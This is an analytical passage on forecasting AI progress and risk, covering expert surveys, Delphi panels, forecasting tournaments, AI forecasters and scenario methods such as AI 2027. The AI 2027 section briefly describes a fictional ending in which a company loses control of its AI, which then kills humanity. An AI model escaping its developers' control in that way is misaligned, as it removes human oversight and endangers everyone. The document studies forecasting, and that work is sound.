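An average of several forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. Each will now say 80%, so any average of their forecasts will also be 80%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by sixteen and say 94%. Forecasters therefore sometimes "extremise" a combined forecast, moving it further from the starting probability. This makes sense only if the people being combined know different things.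 A panel of AI researchers who have read the same papers has less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Averaging forecast dates takes extra care because some are very far off and some people answer "never". In the 2018 survey, the median respondent gave even odds that within 50 years a single system would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The mean answer was 106 years. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer that Gruetzemacher and colleagues took to mean never, and a mean can't include those answers.

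The spread of individual medians also understates the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Since variances add, a planner who looks only at the spread of medians underestimates the standard deviation by about 30%.

### Letting people see each other's answers

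In the Delphi method that Gordon and Helmer used at RAND, a facilitator collects anonymous estimates with reasons, sends everyone a summary, and asks for revised estimates. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity stops a senior or forceful member from dominating, and participants can learn from the summary about facts they overlooked.

The evidence that the Delphi method improves forecasts is mixed. In 1977, Basu and Schroeder reported a case in which Delphi predicted a new product's sales over two years to within 3–4%, while statistical methods missed by 10–15% and ordinary discussion by about 20%. But Delphi has also produced many poor results, and sales over two years are much easier to predict than technology over thirty.

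The formula for averages shows why growing agreement between Delphi rounds may not be a sign of success, though it is often taken as one. If the five forecasters in the example all moved to their mean of 13.6%, their average individual score would improve from 0.053 to 0.019, even though the group had learned nothing and its combined forecast was unchanged. A fair test of Delphi compares the combined forecast from the last round with the one from the first. Where people converged only to avoid standing out, the planner has also lost the information in their disagreement.

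Researchers still use the method for AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming cost-effective countermeasures, they still put five above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

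The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a far lower figure from a different panel, a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from how "catastrophe" was defined. The MIT study counted a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The 0.3% forecast covered only events that kill a tenth of humanity.

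### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, was the most ambitious attempt to get experts and skilled forecasters to reach agreement through argument. It had 169 participants, of whom Hadshar counts 80 as superforecasters and 89 as experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They worked first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with a summary of another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

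At the end, the two groups' median estimates for 2100 were still far apart.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 1% | 6% |

The figures for AI come from the AI experts alone. Some news reports, including IDM's, give 3% as the tournament's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, but the superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of that.

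Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, since people who share all their reasons and respect each other's judgement should move closer to agreement. Their explanation is that people look for support for what they already believe when no result will come soon enough to expose their mistakes. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

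Different starting points could produce much the same stalemate without any bias, because people who agree about the evidence but begin from different base rates still end far apart. To converge, they would have to discuss which reference class to use rather than discuss the evidence for longer, and each would have to treat the other's starting point as a sign that their own might be wrong. The participants apparently did little of either in four months of argument.

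The experts were also not a random sample. The organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, whose members had mostly joined because they thought the danger was serious. Selection may have biased the superforecasters in the other direction, because they earned their title on questions about elections, prices and conflicts that resolved within about a year, where expecting little change is usually right.

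### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
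| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate than the experts'. How much this should raise trust in the experts depends on how independent the four results are. Multiplying each group's probabilities together makes the full set of outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were unrelated. But all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to a single observation, and the ratio for one typical outcome is only about two and a half.

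The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, respectively, but the real figure was 0.01 million. A planner therefore can't correct such forecasts by moving every date in the same direction.

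Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Among these groups, the most and least accurate differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, as expected from the formula for averages.

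Individual participants, however, did not beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. There was weak evidence that the combined median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. Even so, a forecaster who asks a panel about a quantity with good historical data should first write down what the trend implies, then ask the panel for reasons to depart from it.

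The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range views deserved more trust, but the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 was close to zero for every kind of risk. The results therefore support neither the superforecasters' lower estimates nor the experts' higher ones, even though the experts were more accurate about AI progress. Someone could foresee exactly how fast AI would improve and still be wrong about whether people would lose control of it. The test also had so few questions about AI that it might have missed a real connection. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

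### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which can show whether they learn from events in a way that a one-time survey can't. The panel began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and the institute plans to continue it until 2028. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and most questions have resolution criteria, so the institute can score the answers to those questions when they resolve.

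The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey wave, from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

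These dates are conditional, so reporting 2050 as the experts' median for AGI ignores the 20% chance that the condition isn't met. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it is met gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s, and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because medians taken across people don't multiply exactly.

The panel earlier reported an expected share of votes as a probability, an error since corrected. The wording also avoids this error, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The question still depends on a verdict that may never come, since the panel is due to end decades before 2050.

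Repeating a question shows how opinions change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 includes electricity, and level 9 includes agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, so the gap between the groups roughly halved, even though no one had organised a debate between them.

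In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median estimate was 5% with no condition on AI progress, 2% if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. The 5% estimate is less than half what AI experts gave in 2022 for a nearly identical event, although AI had advanced much faster than they expected. The most likely reason for the lower estimate is that LEAP chose its experts for their standing in AI, economics and policy, not for an interest in existential risk.

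Experts and superforecasters in the same wave gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

The panel's early record on AI progress looks much like the tournament's. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of the year, a forecast that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) counts among recent underestimates. In the spring of 2026, experts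 expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader could have done well by expecting whatever those leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months. LEAP's panel may therefore be underestimating progress too, since Murphy and colleagues found that nearly all of its forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings. But company leaders have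 products to sell and money to raise, and one period of rapid growth cannot show how their forecasts would do in a slump.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now answer forecasting questions themselves. They search for news, look up how often similar events have happened and often combine estimates from several language models, at a small fraction of the cost of a human panel. The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each fortnightly round has 500 yes-or-no questions, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025). Half come from data series, such as whether an inflation measure will rise, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

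At that time superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty. Extending the trend implied that the best model would match superforecasters in November 2026. In February 2026 LEAP published its panelists' own guesses. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

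In July 2026, the accuracy of AI systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above superforecasters on the market questions, which require more judgement about one-off events.

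Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what this proves. It notes in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts that are two years old. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions gets weaker with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *The copier line* adds that the superforecasters' score rests on 57 resolved market questions and 521 data questions. The two categories have equal weight, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one data question. An AI can also do well on market questions by repeating the market's price, and Bastani and colleagues found that one leading model had done almost exactly that.

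Live contests avoid stale comparisons between AI systems and human forecasters. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus gave 99 identical questions to ten professional forecasters and to a team of the best AI systems. The professionals won by a margin small enough to be chance, after winning by a wide margin in the previous comparison, in 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, compares such wins to results in exhibition matches. Together, the contests make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as equal to top human forecasters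 on questions that resolve within months.

That is far from showing skill over decades. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest horizons. An AI system's great advantage is that it can read everything relevant and work out explicit base rates in minutes, which helps a lot in forecasting next quarter's inflation but much less in forecasting an unprecedented event. Human skill also declines over longer horizons. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Tetlock's twenty-five-year results show that some human skill can persist over much longer horizons, but no AI system took part in that study.

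Astral Codex Ten identifies two further gaps in AI systems' forecasting that matter to AI strategy. First, planners mostly want conditional forecasts, such as how a treaty would change the risk, but AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Second, AI systems have repeated the human mistake of expecting AI to progress too slowly. Telling a system to assume fast progress does not fix this, because the system then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

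The Forecasting Research Institute publishes AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe, and they are higher than the experts'. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 12.3% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by 2100, compared with 5% from LEAP's experts. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute cites the models' accuracy on ForecastBench as one reason to take such figures seriously. But the 2022 tournament found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, and nobody has shown such a link for AI systems. The models were also trained on much of what people have written about AI risk, so their agreement with a worried expert is not independent support for that expert's view.

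AI could let researchers test fifty-year forecasting without waiting fifty years. They could train a model only on text written before some past date, then ask it to forecast the decades that followed. They would have to check that nobody had added later notes or corrections to the text. Telling a present-day model to ignore later events doesn't work, because its training on them still improves its answers. A model trained only on the older text would have far less to learn from than today's systems, so a poor result might reflect a weak forecaster rather than an unpredictable future.

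## Forecasting the path of AI development

Forecasters mostly use surveys, models and tournaments to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. A planner also needs to know the path: which methods will succeed, in what order and how fast abilities will arrive, who will lead, and how governments will respond. A safety researcher who correctly expects transformative AI in 2035 but is wrong about how it will work may spend ten years on a problem that never comes up.

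The arrival date of transformative AI is easier to forecast than the path to it, because a forecast of 2035 can still come true if one method stalls and another takes over. Forecasting the path also requires predicting which method succeeds, and the number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of open questions. Five questions with three possible answers each give 3⁵, or 243, paths, so even the most likely path may be improbable.

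Many specific predictions about AI turn out wrong even within a single year. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

### Why the path is hard to foresee

Much of the path depends on designs that nobody has invented. Describing such a design in full would amount to inventing it, so a forecaster can offer only a rough sketch. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, expected developers to lose interest in making models bigger and to let them run longer before answering. Developers began letting models run longer in 2024, with the first reasoning models. But Kokotajlo thought the gains would come from "bureaucracies", which combine many runs of a model and divide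 the work among them. He expected that in 2024 a model writing notes to itself would still get distracted and drift into nonsense, but OpenAI's breakthrough that September was a single model trained to write such notes.

Abilities also arrive unevenly. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), a British government study, describes progress as "jagged", with AI outperforming people with doctorates on some open-ended science questions while still failing at other tasks. A machine with one expert skill may lack the ordinary skills that usually go with it in people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional AI of early 2026 that knows nearly every programming language but is bad at video games it has never played. For existential risk, the order in which abilities arrive may matter more than the date. If AI becomes excellent at hacking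 two years before it can do useful safety research, those two years are much more dangerous than they would be if the order were reversed.

Forecasters usually track AI abilities through benchmarks, which can be a poor guide to real work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer validated it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Someone who had extrapolated the validation scores would have expected hospitals to rely on such tools soon, and would have been wrong even if the scores had kept rising as predicted.

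The path of AI development also depends on decisions by a few investors and officials. When the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. No one could have predicted that from trends in capability. In *AI 2027*'s scenario for the same year, the Department of Defense quietly buys more services from the leading company.

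Predictions about who will lead have done no better. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades well-known forecasts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting advantage, because the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max are only about three to six months behind.

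A forecast can change what it predicts. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published his 2021 scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Vice-President J. D. Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. In September 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Officials who read a story about an AI race with China might decide to slow down, or they might decide that they have to win. Kokotajlo discussed this danger of self-fulfilling prophecy in an interview with Jasmine Sun.

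An honest forecaster has to account for the forecast's own effect on the outcome. Suppose she thinks the chance of a disaster is 30% if officials ignore her and 10% if they listen, and that they are equally likely to do either. Her forecast should be 20%.

### Open-ended work and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, base their view of the whole path on two of these difficulties, the gap between benchmarks and real work and the dependence on institutions. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society.

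Kapoor and colleagues chart other views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing the technology. People who defend existing professions and rules see the obstacles clearly but treat them as permanent. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

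Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Optimists say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, while sceptics reply that the delay comes from clinical trials, which last for years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics, but think they should also ask whether regulators and researchers can make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. Forecasting AI's effect on medicine therefore depends partly on predicting how drug regulators will behave.

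The same analysis leads them to doubt forecasts in which AI automates AI research and progress explodes. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

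The gap is well supported, since METR's November 2026 tests also found it. The claim that it is growing needs more evidence, namely repeated measurements that show open-ended work falling further behind. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials with newer models. It would also help to know how many papers by ordinary human researchers the same reviewers would reject, since leading AI conferences reject most submissions.

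Their argument about institutions is strongest where hospitals, courts or large firms have to adopt AI. It is weaker inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work on its own research the next day without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. The decisive events of *AI 2027* take place largely inside one company. Poor judgement in the AI and a shortage of computation for experiments may still slow progress inside such a company. A criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid does not have to wait for society to adopt it either. A planner can reasonably expect the economy to change slowly while the most dangerous abilities arrive quickly.

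### Multiplying the steps

One way to forecast a path is to list everything that has to happen and estimate how likely each step is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Both worked in AI, one at the drug company GSK and the other at OpenAI. They asked whether, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and be in use on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

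| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
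| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising one | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Only the third of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten estimates looks extreme. The result is low mainly because ten probabilities are multiplied together. If each were 60%, the total would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The contest's judges had put the chance of such AI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. To reach that range, ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of 79% to 92%, whereas the geometric average of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimates is 58%. Differences at each step that look like matters of judgment can therefore change the total a hundredfold.

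Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a small number. They discuss two ways this method could mislead, and believe they have avoided both.

One is to treat connected steps as separate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance, and a 50% chance that it turns out to be hard, in which case each has a 30% chance. Looked at alone, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying gives 0.6%. The true chance that all ten succeed is

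½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ = 17%

Each success is evidence that AI is easy. The chance of the next success rises from 60% to 75% after one success and to 84% after two, and then approaches 90%. Multiplication is still correct if the forecaster uses these rising figures. But few people can really imagine a world in which six unlikely things have already happened, so forecasters tend to keep using estimates that suit the present world.

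Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make some adjustments. In their imagined world, companies build chip factories much faster than today and chips are far cheaper, but frightened governments are also more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it. Some estimates still seem low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of good robots at only 60%, even in a world where software can already do an engineer's thinking for less than $25 an hour and companies could set millions of artificial engineers to work on robots. The strongest reason for a low figure is that such software might not arrive until 2041, leaving little time to build anything.

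The other mistake is to overlook alternative routes. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 60% chance of success, and each also has a workaround that succeeds half the time if the first approach fails. Each step then has an 80% chance, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.6% to 11%. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this argument against pessimistic technology forecasts in general. Sceptics tend to show that one route is blocked and conclude that nobody will reach the goal, although a technology needs only one working route and inventors are looking for all of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders link to Gwern's essay when they agree that high confidence in any scenario is unwise.

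They tried to allow for unknown routes by wording the steps broadly, so that "the necessary algorithms" covers any design. Their 16% for running costs relies on a much more specific estimate, that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra used. They allow for a wide range around it, but someone who started from Cotra's figure would consider this step far more likely. The total could also be too low because of unforeseen routes or too high because of unforeseen obstacles. A figure below 1% is therefore too confident, but the chain makes it easy to see where two people disagree.

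The figure is also not an estimate of existential risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that if a superintelligent system could destroy humanity in a single act, it would not matter what an hour of its work cost or whether it could do every ordinary job. Removing the steps about running costs, robots and mass production leaves a chance of about 9%, more than twenty times the original figure. This calculation is rough, since they estimated the later steps assuming the removed ones had succeeded, and AI that passes the first two steps might still not be dangerous.

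### Building a set of futures

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for AI development without relying on a single forecast of its path. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, describes it as a family of methods for testing strategies against several plausible futures.

The work starts with choosing drivers, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which plans would succeed. The Government Office for Science uses six: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how well countries cooperate. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25 candidates. According to its account of the method, CFG dropped those that were mainly causes or consequences of others and kept nine, including whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research.

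Drivers are more useful in combination than separately. Convergence Analysis points out that if alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) is easy, it might be better for AGI to arrive early, because people would enjoy the benefits sooner. Considering the two drivers separately, most people would prefer easy alignment and a later arrival. But the number of combinations multiplies with each driver added. Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations, and one study that Convergence Analysis reviews had 14 drivers with several values each, giving more than 15 million.

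Planners therefore discard self-contradictory combinations and group the rest into a few scenarios. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science used five drivers with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Its team checked every outcome against every other for contradictions and kept 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 set also has five scenarios. Progress slows in two, continues in two, and accelerates sharply in one.

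This stage involves more judgement than is apparent from the numbers. CFG ruled out an escalating government race between America and China unless AI had automated AI research, because it thought neither country would otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. Yet governments can race because they fear what a technology will become. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, though it did not think such futures unlikely. So even if four of the five futures in such a set include mass unemployment, the probability of mass unemployment is not necessarily 80%.

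The planner then tests a policy by imagining it in each future. For example, a law that requires independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful model might work well in the British scenario called Slow Burn, where progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, powerful open models are widely available, and the tests would not cover versions that users modify later. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and a developer might use a dangerous system in its own laboratory for months before releasing it. The planner could respond by extending the law to internal use and spending more on defences that work no matter who has the model.

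A set of scenarios can still be useful when one of them turns out to be wrong. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings, and favours none of them. In the Plateau scenario, a shortage of good data and investment has stalled progress by late 2026. That did not happen, although progress could still stall later. Anyone who planned with all five scenarios can still use the other four.

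This flexibility makes such a set of scenarios very hard to prove wrong. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios. A planner who cannot afford to prepare for everything still has to decide which futures to spend the most on preparing for. Convergence Analysis accepts this and presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. If a plan works in some futures and fails in others, it is worth forecasting which group is more likely.

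### Single detailed stories

Kokotajlo takes the opposite approach and commits to one path. For *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. He argued that most authors choose an ending and work backwards, whereas real events don't unfold towards a chosen ending. He expected the world to diverge quickly from his account, and challenged anyone who later criticised it to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one written in 2021.

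*AI 2027* credits his earlier scenario with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, models that reason step by step, heavy use of computation while a model is answering, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten notes that the export controls came sooner than he expected, as did an AI that could play the negotiation game Diplomacy well.

Kokotajlo predicted society less accurately than technology. He expected AI propaganda to become very powerful and to help split the internet into rival ideological territories by 2026, but propaganda did not materialise on that scale. He also expected chatbot growth to be slowing by 2024 because most likely users would already have joined. Instead, ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. The scenario's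 good record on technology deserves some weight, but people single it out because it did well, and nobody has counted how many similar scenarios from 2021 failed.

*AI 2027*, the sequel, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems surpass all humans at all tasks during 2027. In one ending, OpenBrain races ahead and loses control of its AI, which kills humanity. In the other, more hopeful ending, the company slows down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded that draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

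AI 2027 warns that its scenario is much less reliable after 2026. Up to then it mostly extends straight trends, but from 2027 AI's effect on AI research dominates, and it estimates that that year's changes could happen up to five times faster or slower. When it was published, its contributors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* explains why a scenario like *AI 2027* tends to underestimate how long events will take. *AI 2027* repeatedly chooses the most plausible next step, and a house renovation planned that way can take twice as long as expected. Suppose a project has six stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking a year. A scenario that assumes the likelier duration for every stage finishes in 18 months. The average time is almost 40 months, and the chance that every stage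 takes only three months is about 5%.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first part of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. They concluded that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

The predictions in AI 2027 varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months,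 whereas the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that events follow the same path as the story, only more slowly. But the path had already changed, because revenue was ahead of the story, programming scores were behind it, and the race was closer than it described.

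The 65% also depends on how AI Futures Project combines its predictions. When it weights all 15 measurable predictions equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%. It prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computation, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, though it published every prediction and result so that others could check. It made those forecasts less than nine months ahead, mostly from existing trends, so a good score is weak evidence for the parts of the story that matter most to existential risk.

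A later prediction looks less accurate. At the pace of *AI 2027*, AI would succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take people about 120 hours by the end of 2026. METR's highest figure for public models in November was 27 hours, at a success rate of only 50%. Even allowing for METR's changes to its tasks, AI was probably at least two doublings in task length behind the scenario.

### From prediction to plan

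AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. It forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default and describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay it until 2040. The plan relies on an agreement that each country can verify, openness about AI development, and wide access to AI's benefits, as Kokotajlo explains in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even with this delay, the economy might double every year.

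| | Purpose | Number of futures | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | Prediction | One | Compare each year with events |
| *AI 2027* | Prediction | One, with two endings | Compare dates and quantities with events |
| *AI 2040* | Recommendation | One | Ask whether governments and companies could and would do it |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Testing policies | Five, with no likelihoods | See whether it reveals weaknesses in plans |

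*AI 2040* can succeed as a plan even if nobody follows it, but the events it describes have to be possible. One reader objected that the story requires politicians to accept by 2028 that AI policy and relations with China are inseparable, and that it ignores the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan.

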